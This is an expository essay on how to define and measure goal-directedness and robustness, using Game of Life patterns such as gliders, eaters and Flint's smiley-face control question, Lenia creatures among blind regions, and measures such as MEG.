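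Every system has at least one permissible goal, if only a trivial one that all behaviours achieve equally well. It would be more informative to have a goal that only one behaviour achieves best, because that goal would tell us exactly what the system does. McGregor and his co-authors prove that such a goal exists if and only if the system is deterministic:

- If the system is deterministic, imagine an environment in which its first departure from its actual behaviour removes all further chance of success. Behaving exactly as it does is then the only optimal behaviour.
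- If the system is random, its behaviour is a mixture of deterministic behaviours. Should the mixture be optimal, those behaviours would be optimal too, so it would not be the only one.

This applies to any fixed, finite region of the board in Conway's Game of Life. The region's cells are the output and the cells bordering it are the input, and together they determine what the region contains at the next step. The region is therefore a deterministic system whether it contains an eater, a block or random soup, and in each case there is a goal for which its behaviour is uniquely optimal.

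McGregor and his co-authors call their result a no-go theorem "in a sense", because it means that being optimal for some goal cannot distinguish agents from anything else. They add that the contrived goals in the proof will rarely help explain a real agent, and that their framework doesn't yet provide a way to judge which attributions are better than others. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) use a stricter test, which requires that a system's internal states can be consistently interpreted as beliefs that it acts on optimally.

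### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a score, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. Their first example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with a piece of cheese at the left or right end with equal probability. The mouse sees where the cheese is and runs towards it 80% of the time. The calculation has five steps:

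1. Choose a decision variable, the behaviour to be explained. Here it is the direction in which the mouse runs.
2. Choose a utility function. Let it be +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. The mouse's average utility is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.
3. For each average utility that some behaviour could attain, find the most random behaviour that attains it, i.e. the one with the highest entropy. This gives one prediction for every level of competence, with no further assumptions about the mouse. Each prediction makes the probability of an option proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). With β = 0, the mouse runs left or right at random, and the larger β is, the more reliably it picks the better option.
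4. Find the prediction that fits the mouse best. Here β is ln 2, which gives a probability of 0.8 for running towards the cheese.
5. Take the average natural logarithm of the probability that this prediction gives to the mouse's actual choices, and subtract the same average for a coin toss. The score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

A mouse that always runs to the cheese scores 0.69 nats, the maximum for one choice between two options. That maximum is exactly 1 bit, the same score Yudkowsky's measure gives a success that had a 50% chance by default.

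A mouse that always runs right gets the cheese half the time and scores 0. If the cheese were always on the right, the same mouse would score 0.69. So the score depends on the range of contexts, for much the same reason as in Shah's example. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the utility function predicts its choices equally well with a negative β. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

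They prove that the score does not change if we multiply the utility function by a nonzero number or add a constant, and that it is zero if the system's choices cannot affect the utility. When the goal is unknown, they take the highest score from a class of candidate utility functions. If the class is too wide, it can include the goal of making exactly the choices the system makes, and any deterministic behaviour gets the highest possible score for that goal. They therefore recommend candidates that depend on the state of the world and not on the system's own actions.

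MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a 4-by-10 grid, where an agent has to get from one top corner to the other without falling off the cliff between them. In their first experiment, they replaced a growing share of the agent's best moves with random ones. As random moves rose from 10% to 90%, the score for the agent's actual goal fell from 2.4 to almost zero, and the score over a class of candidate goals fell from 26.1 to 0.09.

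In the second experiment, the agent always behaved optimally, but its goal became easier to reach. The score for this goal was 37.8 when the goal was a single square, 21.4 when it covered two, 16.8 for three and 18.9 for four. According to MacDermott and colleagues, the score fell overall because more behaviours do well when the goal is easy, so doing well is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing it. The score over candidate goals stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent kept heading for the nearest goal squares and so behaved as if only those counted.

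This offers a new answer to Krakovna and Kumar's question of how to measure the size of a property P. We can count the behaviours that would have achieved P equally well, instead of counting the states in P.

### What it would take to score an eater

An eater makes no choices that we could use as a decision variable. If we said that its cells "choose" whether to be alive at the next step, any alternative to its actual behaviour would break Life's update rule.

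A better candidate is the choice of the pattern itself. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, needs a way to attribute preferences to groups of cells in a cellular automaton, because he wants to define an ethics based on satisfying preferences. He equates "u is the goal of this structure" with "somebody who wanted to maximise u chose this structure". Bayes' theorem then gives

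P(u | structure) = P(structure | u) × P(u) / P(structure)

where P stands for probability. The first factor on the right is high if the structure is good at maximising u and few others are as good. The second is the plausibility of u before we look at the structure, and it is low for complicated goals made to fit one particular structure. Oesterheld leaves open exactly how the imagined chooser behaves, and MEG can fill this gap.

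Neither paper combines the two, but the calculation is short. The eater's mask covers 28 cells, so there are 2²⁸ ways to fill it. Let the decision be which filling to use, made before we draw a context at random from a finite set C. The utility is 1 if the trajectory achieves the property P and 0 if it does not. Suppose the eater achieves P in every context, and N of the possible fillings do so, including the eater. The best prediction is then that the chooser picks one of these N at random, and the eater's score in bits is

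log₂(2²⁸ / N) = 28 − log₂ N

This is Yudkowsky's measure again, with a random filling as the default. If P is trivial, every filling achieves it, so N is 2²⁸ and the score is zero. A pattern that succeeds in most but not all contexts can also get partial credit, which the context definition doesn't allow.

One weakness of this measure is that its maximum score depends on the size of the mask. On an otherwise empty board, at least five fillings of the block's 16-cell mask lead to a lone block in the same place, namely the block itself and the four versions with one cell missing. The block therefore scores at most 16 − log₂ 5 = 13.7 bits, whereas an eater's score could be as high as 28. Another weakness is that the block gets a positive score for just staying where it is.

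The third weakness is that the definition still allows contrived targets. For example, a pattern p that explodes into debris can score highly for the target {F(p)}, the board one step later, because few other fillings lead there. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this kind of target by keeping the system's actions out of the utility function. This isn't possible in Life, because the pattern's cells are part of the state on which P depends. Oesterheld's P(u) would help because it gives little weight to such goals, but he acknowledges that this probability is ultimately subjective.

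### In the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no score of this kind measures an objective property of a system. They start with variations on the mouse:

- There is no cheese. Every strategy is then as good as any other, so searching for cheese looks the same as wandering about.
- A stone takes the mouse's place. It cannot move, so again nothing distinguishes its best behaviour from random behaviour.
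- A black hole takes the cheese's place, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it runs.

MEG gives zero in all three cases if the utility depends only on whether the mouse or stone reaches the cheese or the black hole. A measure of evidence ought to give zero when there is no evidence, although Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is also the highest possible score in the grid without cheese, so all behaviours there count as equally goal-directed. MEG does have a limitation in that grid, because a mouse that searches every corner for the missing cheese scores no higher than one that sleeps. The search for the Holy Grail is a familiar example of the same problem. In the black-hole case, MEG does better than the context definition, which counts anything in the mouse's place as robust for ending up in the hole.

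Their stronger objection concerns how finely we describe a goal. A mouse that goes for the cheese may want this particular piece, any cheese at all, or something to stop its hunger. We could tell these apart by swapping the cheese for something else, but each answer could then be split into still finer goals.

In another example, two mice compete for the cheese, and the best move for each depends on what the other does. The arrows in a causal model then form a loop, which MEG cannot handle. Game-theoretic methods can, but they require too much computation as the number of possible decisions grows. Life has no such loop because each state depends only on the one before, though two interacting patterns can still make the outcome hard to predict.

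They argue that looking inside the system doesn't help either, because many different mechanisms can serve the same goal. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and tried to tell from the weights which task each network had learned. Their classifiers did no better than chance. This shows only that one way of reading raw weights failed. The information may still be there, and they admit that the choice of classifier may be to blame. Running the networks on a few test inputs might well have separated the two groups.

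Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a modelling framework fits a system. They recommend studying goal-directed behaviour in simulations with several agents. They also want researchers to state the assumptions behind the measures, but don't reject the measures altogether.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They take four conditions for agency from earlier work: a system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal and adapt its behaviour to its inputs. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a prior choice. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° can count as having the goal of setting it to 20°, unless we have some principle for excluding such goals. They call the four choices a reference frame, and leave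 a formal definition and proof to future work.

The term suggests a more moderate conclusion than "there is no fact of the matter". A passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 km/h relative to the track, and anyone can check either fact after choosing a frame. *The Veto Variable* (2026) answers the charge of mere interpretation in a similar way. It cites formal measures of goal-directedness, which it says make the interpretation explicit and relative to candidate goals. This defends the measures but grants most of what Rajcic and Søgaard claim.

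Newer work mostly aims to supplement behavioural scores. Everitt and colleagues (2025) first estimate a language model's capabilities, then compare its performance on a task with the best those capabilities would allow. This distinguishes a model that lacks an ability from one that has it but doesn't use it fully. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that Everitt and colleagues' measure differs from plain performance and carries over between tasks. The paper's own evaluation looks for information about the goal inside the model, so that the model's actions can be judged against how it represents the situation as well as against the actual situation. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from systems that store and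 stabilise information about them.

The 2026 evaluation also lists assumptions under which behaviour could identify an agent's goal in principle. The observer must see everything and be free to design new environments, and the agent must act optimally and generalise perfectly. The first two assumptions are unrealistic for language models but hold in Life, where we can inspect every cell and place a pattern in any context. The optimality assumption, however, has no clear meaning for an eater.

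### What is objective about robustness

Given a pattern p, a mask, a property P and a context set C, the rule of Life determines whether p achieves P in every context in C. Two people must agree on the answer even if one thinks the eater wants to be alone and the other thinks it wants nothing. Unlike MEG, this test requires neither probabilities for the contexts nor a default behaviour for comparison.

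The observer still chooses the pattern p, the mask, the property P and the contexts C. The observer can avoid choosing C by reporting the whole basin B(p, P), which is determined by p, the mask and P. There is no similar way to avoid choosing P. Even the minimal property, the smallest one that p achieves throughout C, may not be unique. The definition doesn't determine p either, because p can be any finite arrangement of cells.

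With the pattern and contexts fixed, two observers can therefore name different goals for the same eater and both be right about its robustness. One might say that it keeps itself intact, the other that it clears its lane of gliders. They could compare these descriptions by adding contexts in which only one holds. Among the 56 lanes on which a glider can hit the eater, some collisions leave it intact but with debris on the board, which fits only the first description. Others destroy everything, including the eater, which fits only the second. The test shows how far each description holds, but it does not establish either as the eater's real goal.

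## Which Game of Life patterns are robust, and against what?

Life enthusiasts usually design a complete starting board and study what follows from it. When Krakovna and Kumar looked for robust patterns, they had seen little work on how one pattern fares in many surroundings, as one of them said in the comments under *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*. But the cognitive scientist Randall Beer had studied the glider systematically in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (2014), testing it in every possible immediate surrounding.

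### Sixteen million surroundings for one glider

A glider alternates between two shapes as it travels. Beer calls them the wedge and the rocket:

```
wedge     rocket

.O.       O.O
..O       .OO
OOO       .O.
```

Rotations and mirror images give eight versions of each of the glider's two shapes. Beer's definition of a glider includes the five live cells and the dead cells that touch them, because a glider cannot keep its form unless these are dead. Krakovna and Kumar's default mask covers exactly these 22 cells. Another 24 cells surround them, and each can be alive or dead, which gives 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 possible surroundings. Beer put both shapes into each of these surroundings, left the rest of the board empty, applied the rule once and checked whether a glider was still there.

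The surroundings destroyed the wedge in 99.57% of cases and the rocket in 99.87%. In the remaining cases, the glider often did something different from what it does on an empty board:

| Shape at the start | Number of surroundings | Result after one step |
|---|---|---|
| Wedge | 8,320 | A rocket, as on an empty board |
| Wedge | 21,112 | Still a wedge, heading in the same direction |
| Wedge | 43,008 | A rocket heading in the opposite direction |
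| Rocket | 15,456 | A wedge, as on an empty board |
| Rocket | 7,040 | Still a rocket, turned through 90° |

Krakovna and Kumar compared the glider to a satellite because it does not return to its old course after a disturbance redirects it. Beer's counts support the comparison. Of the 72,440 surroundings that a wedge survives, about 60% turn it round, and only 11% leave it as it would have been on an empty board.

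A glider can change direction or shape without being destroyed only if there are live cells in at least two separate places around it. A second glider can touch the first in only one place, so on an otherwise empty board it can destroy the first glider or leave it unaffected, but cannot turn it.

The percentages make the glider look more fragile than it would be on an ordinary board. They count all surroundings equally, so on average 12 of the 24 surrounding cells are alive, whereas in ash only about 3% of cells are. A single live cell destroys the glider much less often. By a hand count of neighbours, it destroys the wedge, in Beer's sense, from 11 of the 24 positions and has no effect from the other 13. For the rocket, the numbers are 10 and 14.

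The rule explains why one extra live cell can do so much damage to a glider. Several dead cells at the glider's edge have two live neighbours, so a third brings them to life. The extra cell can also keep a dead cell from coming alive by giving it four live neighbours instead of three.

### The cognitive domain as a basin

Beer took the term "cognitive domain" from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who define living things as systems that keep producing their own components. Such a system's cognitive domain is the set of all interactions it can undergo without losing its identity. Beer treats the glider as a toy model of a self-producing system, and its cognitive domain consists of the disturbances it survives and their effects on it. He admits that this use of "cognitive" is controversial and that "domain of interactions" would be more neutral.

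Under the context definition, each surrounding is a context, and the surroundings that the glider survives resemble a basin of attraction for the property "there is a glider on the board". If a trajectory only had to achieve this property at some step, the basin would contain every surrounding, because Beer puts a glider on the board at step zero. Fixing the property, i.e. having a glider at every step from some step onwards, is closer to what Beer means by survival. His one-step test is weaker than that, because a glider that survives the first step may die at the second.

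Beer therefore also let the wedge and its surroundings run on undisturbed:

| Steps | Surroundings in which the wedge has survived |
|---|---|
| 1 | 72,440 |
| 2 | 4,458 |
| 5 | 2,362 |
| More than 10 | 2,241 |

About one surrounding in 7,500 is left at the end. After the second step, the survivors no longer change course or shape in any unusual way, so most of the selection happens almost at once.

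Even the last row isn't exactly the basin for fixing the property, because Beer requires the same glider to survive throughout. If it disappears and the debris later forms another glider, the trajectory may fix "there is a glider on the board", but Beer counts the original as dead. For the same reason, he rejects the devices that Life enthusiasts use to turn gliders. In every case he examined, the device destroys the incoming glider and makes a new one a few steps later. Under the context definition, we cannot distinguish a surviving glider from a replacement. The cognitive domain also records whether the glider went straight on, turned or reversed, whereas a basin is only a set of contexts.

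In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul (2024) worked out the glider's survival limits from how its cells depend on one another, without testing each surrounding. They also let the next ring of 32 cells vary. With both rings free, a glider survives one step in 0.13% of arrangements, compared with 0.28% when the outer ring is dead (averaged over the two shapes). The outer ring matters even in a single step because the glider moves. Some cells in its new border were outside the old one, and their next state depends on cells further out.

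### Patterns that withstand something in particular

When Krakovna and Kumar asked for robust patterns, Oscar Cunningham listed some examples but warned that changing anything in a typical Life pattern makes the whole pattern explode, leaving the usual ash and a few escaping gliders. Large machines are fragile too. In *Agency in Conway's Game of Life* (2021), Flint shows a computer made of Life cells that adds whole numbers, and says it would stop working if almost any of its live cells were switched off at any time.

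Cunningham's first example is the eater2, the larger still life we met earlier. According to the Life Lexicon's entry *eater2*, it takes longer than an ordinary eater to recover from each bite, but it can eat a glider in a position that would destroy an ordinary eater. Because the pattern is also symmetric, it can eat gliders along four adjacent lanes.

A highway robber is a device that eats gliders on a lane right at its edge but leaves gliders on the next lane unharmed. A staggered row of robbers, each covering one lane, can therefore form a wall against gliders from one direction. But Cunningham points out that the wall has to run at a very oblique angle to the gliders, and that it fails if two gliders arrive on the same lane too close together, since a robber needs time to recover.

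He also mentions spaceships that nothing can catch from behind. A pattern can spread into empty space by at most one cell every two steps, measuring distance as horizontal plus vertical cells. The glider moves one cell across and one cell down every four steps, so it travels at exactly this limit, and the effects of anything that happens far enough behind it never reach it.

This makes the glider robust within an infinite set of contexts, but only because it moves away without contact. By the test for contact described earlier, these contexts provide no evidence about how well a glider withstands a disturbance. Beer's counts show that the result is different for objects in front of it.

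Some spaceships can survive hitting an obstacle. The Life Lexicon reports that in October 2000 David Bell found a self-repairing component in a spaceship that moves at a quarter of a cell per step. Stephen Silver noticed that the component could delete beehives, and a month later he found the smallest known spaceship of that speed with this component. This spaceship somewhat resembles Krakovna and Kumar's hypothetical "mobile eater", since it can remove an object and keep moving. But it doesn't search for objects, because it travels in a straight line whether or not there is a beehive to delete.

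### One cell or one glider

The block recovers from losing any one of its four cells, but adding a single cell at any of 28 positions ruins it. In 2021, Cunningham described it as an open problem whether any pattern recovers from every change to a single cell. The empty board does, so the question concerns patterns with live cells. LifeWiki's *Problem*, which lists open and formerly open problems, had no entry for this one in September 2026, so the list doesn't show whether anyone has solved it since.

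The corresponding problem for gliders is on the list and still open. The problem is to find a bounded pattern that destroys a single glider arriving from any direction and on any lane, and whose own later behaviour is unaffected. For a still life p, this means being robust for {p} within the set of all contexts that contain one approaching glider and nothing else. The ordinary eater succeeds on one of the 56 lanes on which a glider can hit it. Allan Wechsler asked in 1992 whether a finite stable pattern could defend itself against any single glider.

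One difficulty is that a warning sent through empty space cannot overtake the glider, because the glider already moves at the speed limit. A pattern that sees a glider coming from a distance has no time to put an obstacle in its way. Cunningham's own proposal gets round this by letting the glider hit something expendable:

1. Build a wall around some construction machinery, designed so that it collapses in a predictable way when a glider hits it.
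2. Make sure that the collapse sends out no gliders of its own, and that the debris is the same wherever the wall was hit.
3. Let the collapse trigger the machinery, which clears the debris and rebuilds the wall.

The second step matters because the machinery follows a fixed programme. If the debris varied, the programme would work for some impacts and make things worse for others. A ring of copies of the pattern around any object would also shield that object from any single glider. But the repairs would be so slow that a second glider a million steps later could still get through, and Cunningham doesn't claim that the pattern would withstand anything other than gliders.

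In March 2025, a member of the ConwayLife forum called Jormungant posted an unfinished design along these lines in the thread *Construction Challenges and Ideas*, in which a wall burns away like a fuse when a glider hits it. With the right number of segments, the burning always releases a glider on exactly one side. The design still needed machinery to detect that the wall had gone, clean up and rebuild it. One such wall would stop gliders from two directions over a range as wide as the builder likes.

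Arrays of highway robbers can already do that, but they take up much more space, and the space they need grows in proportion to the range. Jormungant therefore wants nearly all the machinery to fit in the area the wall shields. Four of these units arranged in a square would protect against any single glider except at the corners. He calls the design a near miss. The solution to Wechsler's problem is incomplete because the corners are unprotected and the machinery doesn't exist yet.

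In 1972, John Conway asked whether there is a bounded pattern whose central cell never changes, whatever is placed outside the pattern. This version of the problem is far harder, and LifeWiki also lists it as open. Here C contains every possible context, including any number of gliders arriving together. A wall that needs time for repairs would not be enough, because some contexts include a glider that arrives before the repairs are finished.

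### Flint's control question

The patterns so far only have to protect themselves or remove an intruder. In *Agency in Conway's Game of Life*, Flint asks whether a small pattern could determine what happens to a whole board. The example uses a grid of 10³⁰ by 10³⁰ cells. You choose the starting state of a square of 10²⁰ by 10²⁰ cells in the top-left corner without seeing the rest, which is filled at random. The goal is for the whole grid to look as much as possible like a giant smiley face after 10⁶⁰ steps. The control question, as Flint calls it, is whether any starting state of the square would bring this about.

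His square takes up one part in 10²⁰ of the grid, so the pattern would have to impose an outcome on an area far larger than itself. He suggests that a pattern able to sense, plan and act might manage this, though he doesn't know whether one can exist in Life.

The control question is about robustness. The pattern p is the contents of the corner, the mask is the whole corner, the contexts are all possible fillings of the rest, and P is the set of boards that look enough like the smiley face. Flint's version differs from the definition in that he wants the face at a particular step and doesn't require success in every context.

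He originally left the second point open, but Richard Kennaway, a reader, showed that success in every context is impossible. One possible filling is empty except for a copy of the corner pattern in the opposite corner, rotated by 180 degrees. The starting board then looks the same after half a turn. Life's rule is the same in every direction, so every later board keeps this symmetry, which a smiley face lacks. Another reader, Charlie Steiner, pointed out that the random part might contain a different pattern that pushes the board toward a different outcome.

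Flint therefore suggested requiring success for at least 99% of the fillings, and in an appendix he considers requiring only 1%. These percentages are well defined because the grid is finite and every cell outside the corner has the same chance of being alive. The success rate for the block and the stray cell, by contrast, depended on an arbitrary choice of window.

Some target boards are Gardens of Eden, which no earlier state leads to, so Flint asks only that the final board closely resemble the target. Most other boards are also out of reach. Once the filling is fixed, each arrangement of the corner leads to exactly one final board, and a grid of 10⁶⁰ cells has vastly more possible boards than a corner of 10⁴⁰ cells has arrangements. Flint therefore chooses a target with a short description, such as a smiley face. This also keeps the question from being trivial, because a random board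 practically never turns into a smiley face unaided.

### Clearing the ash

The corner pattern is unlikely to meet another pattern that could compete with it for control of a grid this size. A random grid of 10⁶⁰ cells should contain about 10⁶⁰/2ⁿ copies of any particular arrangement of n cells. That comes to about ten copies of any given 14-by-14 pattern, but only about a one in 50 million chance of any given 15-by-15 pattern. A competing pattern would presumably need far more cells than that.

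Ash is the more serious obstacle. It soon covers the whole random part of the grid, and the corner pattern has to clear it before drawing anything. The rule allows this because many different boards in Life can lead to the same next board, so a cluttered region can become empty without the clutter moving elsewhere. But a machine that sends gliders into ash has no information about what they will hit, and most collisions leave new debris.

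One reader of Flint's post tried to clear a path through a field of ash by slowly firing gliders at it along 20 adjacent lanes, hoping that each collision would destroy more than it created. The collisions instead created more ash, which grew back towards the source of the gliders. Another reader had tried the same thing with glider guns and got the same result. Even successful clearing could be dangerous, because the ash may by chance contain a glider gun and an eater that absorbs its gliders. A machine that removed the eater would be exposed to the stream of gliders.

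Later in 2021, Life enthusiasts developed new methods for clearing large areas of ash. About a year after Flint's post, Dave Greene, co-author of a book on Life, called the progress significant and cited experiments from October 2021. He said the technology was not entirely proven, but a workable way to clear space looked much more likely than it had a year earlier. It would not be foolproof, but he thought it might be reliable enough for a very slow smiley-face constructor to succeed more than 99% of the time. His forecast is encouraging for the 99% version of the control question, but the experiments cleared settled ash and did not build a face.

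Cunningham proposed using these methods for a pattern that would be robust in a more general sense. A machine would clear the area around itself and build copies of itself there, and the copies would do the same. Between itself and each copy, it would leave a wall of random ash, so that an explosion in one would not spread to the others. A copy that met something it couldn't handle would blow up, ideally destroying the obstacle too, and the machines behind it would replace it. To stop the colony from filling the board, each copy could track its distance from the original and stop reproducing beyond a certain limit.

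The clearing methods aren't guaranteed to work on every arrangement of ash, but the colony would still grow if each machine succeeded often enough. Cunningham acknowledged that many details were unresolved, mainly whether a machine could clear enough space before it hit something that made it explode.

The task is much easier when the builder knows what the obstacles look like, as a more recent sketch shows. In the 2025 forum thread, a moderator called dvgrn considered a board crossed by long diagonal lines of live cells, which are stable because each cell has two live neighbours. A known reaction can cut such a line and later repair it. He argued that a machine could probe ahead for lines, use this reaction to cut through each one it found, copy itself to the other side and repair the line behind it. The machine would need enough room to work, and certain narrow spacings between the lines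 would stop it.

Most patterns in Life are therefore fragile, and each robust one withstands only a narrow class of disturbances: gliders on four lanes, gliders from one direction with enough time between them, or the loss of any one of a block's four cells. These patterns respond in a fixed way, which works as long as the disturbance is of the expected kind. Cunningham's two larger designs, the collapsing wall and the colony of machines, were only plans when he described them. They would let a disturbance destroy a part and then replace it, so they would not have to withstand every impact.

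## What do continuous automata and self-sorting lists show?

The smallest disturbance in Life switches one cell fully on or off. Lenia, a family of cellular automata developed by Bert Chan, also allows slight disturbances, because its cells can take any value from 0 to 1. In *Lenia*, Chan (2018) described more than 400 "species" of patterns that resemble microscopic organisms, and called them resilient and adaptive. Later experiments have measured what disturbances some Lenia patterns can withstand, and another experiment has done the same for lists of numbers that sort themselves.

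### The rule of Lenia

To get from one step to the next, apply the following to all cells at once:

1. Take a weighted average of the cells within a certain radius. The weights, called the kernel, depend only on distance and add up to 1. The result is the cell's potential, U.
2. Put U into a growth function G, which returns a number between −1 and 1.
3. Multiply G(U) by a fixed step size and add the result to the cell's value. If the total is below 0 or above 1, set it to 0 or 1.

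A typical growth function is G(U) = 2 exp(−(U − μ)² / 2σ²) − 1, which is highest when U equals μ. With μ = 0.3 and σ = 0.05, a cell grows if its potential is between about 0.24 and 0.36, and shrinks otherwise. If the step size is 0.1, a cell at 0.5 goes to 0.52 when its potential is 0.35, and to 0.43 when its potential is 0.4. Once the kernel, growth function and step size are fixed, Lenia is as deterministic as Life.

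Life has the same form. Its kernel gives each of the eight neighbours a weight of 1/8, its step size is 1, and its growth function is 1 for three live neighbours, 0 for two and −1 for any other number. One extra live neighbour can therefore change growth from 1 to −1. In Lenia, a kernel with a radius of 40 cells covers about 5,000 cells, so changing one of them barely affects the potential of the others, and a small error can fade before it destroys the pattern.

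Patterns in smooth automata can still be fragile. Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search*, report that moving Lenia patterns found by hand often die when they hit an obstacle. But Lenia has many possible rules, so researchers can search for one under which patterns survive. According to *Exploring the Adaptive Behaviors of Particle Lenia* (2023), noise commonly broke the patterns of earlier automata, but versions of Lenia with several interacting layers of cells can produce patterns that withstand it.

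This can't be compared directly with Life's glider. Beer could test the glider in every possible arrangement of its immediate surroundings, but Lenia has far too many arrangements for that, so researchers test a selection.

### Four patterns among blind regions

Cool and colleagues took four travelling patterns from Chan's catalogue, O2u (Orbium), S1s, K4s and K6s, and placed them in environments with blind regions. When a cell computes its potential, it leaves out everything in a blind region and rescales the remaining weights so that they again add up to 1.

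A blind region therefore affects a cell differently from a region of dead cells. Suppose 80% of a cell's kernel weight falls on visible cells, which contribute 0.24 to the average. If the other 20% falls on dead cells, the potential is 0.24, and the cell shrinks very slightly under the growth function above. If it falls on a blind region, the potential is 0.24 / 0.8 = 0.3, and the cell grows at the maximum rate.

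Cool and colleagues built ten environments, with blind regions of various sizes, shapes and spacings. In each environment, they started every pattern in the centre, facing each of 360 directions in turn, and ran it for 2,000 steps, for a total of 3,600 runs per pattern.

Three of the four patterns tended to turn away from the blind regions, which Cool and colleagues call agnosiophobia, or fear of the unknown:

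- O2u travels straight ahead until the kernels of its live cells overlap a blind region. It then turns away, more strongly as it gets closer, and does so most effectively when it approaches at an angle. It survived longest on average.
- K6s often travels along the edge of a blind region instead of turning away at once.
- K4s often follows the edge too, then leaves in a new direction when the edge ends. After some head-on encounters, it collapses into an oscillating shape and re-emerges travelling the opposite way.
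- S1s did not turn away. It died when it met a blind region, and had the shortest average survival.

Nobody designed the rules to produce this behaviour. The patterns begin to turn before they enter a blind region because the kernel extends beyond their live cells. A disturbance in a single place can turn some of them, but not Life's glider.

### When is it still the same pattern?

To say that a pattern survived, we need to recognise it later. This is easy for a still life, which doesn't change, but a travelling Lenia pattern changes slightly at every step, and its cell values also depend on its angle to the grid. Cool and colleagues therefore define "the same creature" by a distance between boards.

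They list the nonzero cell values of each board from highest to lowest, and add zeros so all lists have the same length. The distance between two boards is the average difference between corresponding entries. For example, the lists (0.9, 0.5, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.5, 0) differ by 0.1, 0 and 0.1, so their distance is about 0.067. Moving or rotating a pattern has little effect on the distance, because the lists don't include the cells' positions.

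For each pattern, they took 5,400 snapshots of undisturbed runs from 90 starting angles and used the median of each entry to form the pattern's typical list. The threshold is the largest distance between any snapshot and this typical list. A disturbed pattern has recovered if its average distance from the typical list over five consecutive steps is below the threshold. It is dead if the values of all cells add up to less than 0.01. Any other outcome counts as not recovered, such as when the pattern spreads across the board or settles into another shape.

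This distance ignores how the cells are arranged. In Life, it would treat a glider and a boat as the same, since both have five live cells. Lenia's lists are much more detailed, and Cool and colleagues found that they reliably separated the outcomes of interest. But the threshold doesn't show whether a pattern descends from the one at the start. By this threshold, K4s has recovered when it re-emerges from its oscillating form, whereas Beer would have asked whether the original pattern had survived throughout.

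### The form returns, but the heading may not

To find out what makes the patterns turn, Cool and colleagues placed a permanent three-by-three-cell blind patch at every live cell of each pattern, one at a time. A patch on the right side generally turned the pattern left, and vice versa. The positions where a patch caused a large turn were next to positions where a patch killed the pattern or permanently changed its form.

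In O2u, the lethal places form a thin strip at the centre of the front edge and extend into the pattern's core. The places that cause turns lie ahead of them, so a blind region usually turns the pattern before it reaches the lethal places. Most of the front of S1s is lethal, so little of it can be disturbed harmlessly. No patch killed K6s outright, though some made it spread out or change form. It generally turned only slightly.

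Large turns occurred only when the pattern recovered slowly and was badly distorted along the way, but many such recoveries caused hardly any turn.

Cool and colleagues explain this in terms of attractors. The attractor of a Lenia pattern contains many states, because the same form can occur anywhere on the board and face any direction. After a disturbance, the pattern returns to its form, but the rule works the same way in every direction, so nothing restores the old heading. The more a disturbance distorts the pattern, the closer the pattern comes to the edge of the basin of attraction, beyond which it loses its form. Only trajectories near that edge changed the heading significantly. This is inferred from the recoveries, as nobody has mapped the edge.

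We can restate the experiment in terms of contexts and properties, but we first have to include the blind regions in the state. Each cell then has a value and a fixed label that says whether it is blind. Turning a pattern by one degree has nearly the same effect as turning its surroundings the other way, so each pattern has a set C of 3,600 contexts. The earlier distinction between form alone and form with heading then becomes:

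- P₁: the board is within the distance threshold of the pattern's typical form.
- P₂: the board is in P₁ and the pattern has its original heading.

The starting state has both properties, so we have to ask whether the trajectory fixes them. When O2u turns away and survives, it keeps returning to P₁ but leaves P₂. It survives *because* it leaves P₂. If it had kept its heading, it would have entered the blind region. Still, a single death shows that a pattern isn't robust for P₁ within all of C. Each run lasted only 2,000 steps, so surviving one doesn't prove that the trajectory fixes P₁.

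Being free to turn doesn't guarantee that a pattern will turn away from danger. S1s can also face any direction, but disturbing it seldom leads to a useful turn. Cool and colleagues say that even the three successful patterns could have turned towards the blind regions instead. They tested only four patterns, none of them oscillating, with one kind of disturbance at one spatial scale. They also can't yet predict from a rule alone whether its patterns will turn away.

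### Searching for robust patterns

Cool and colleagues tested existing patterns, but Hamon and colleagues (*Science Advances*, 2025) searched for rules and starting patterns that could get past obstacles. Their obstacles are discs in a separate layer of the grid. Wherever there is an obstacle, the rule removes any live matter from the pattern's layer. Obstacles affect the pattern only by damaging it, so they have no effect on it from a distance.

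The search adjusts 130 numbers that determine the rule, and the starting values in a square of 40 by 40 cells. It works as follows:

1. Try 40 random combinations of a rule and a starting pattern, and record where each pattern ends up after 50 steps.
2. Choose a target position, usually further away than the patterns have reached so far.
3. Take the stored combination that came closest, in most rounds after some random changes, and improve it by gradient descent. The aim is a compact disc of live matter at the target after 50 steps. Eight obstacles are placed at random in one half of the grid for each run.
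4. Test the result with 20 arrangements of obstacles, store it, and go back to step 2. There are 120 rounds in all.

Hamon and colleagues then checked which results still formed a single coherent pattern after 2,000 steps, and which of those moved. They ran each moving pattern 50 times among 24 obstacles, including one placed directly in its path. A pattern's robustness score is the proportion of runs it survived.

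They repeated the whole search ten times and compared it with random search on the same budget of about 117,000 runs:

| | Guided search | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| Moving patterns | 486 | 30 |
| Moving patterns with robustness above 0.95 | 261 | 20 |

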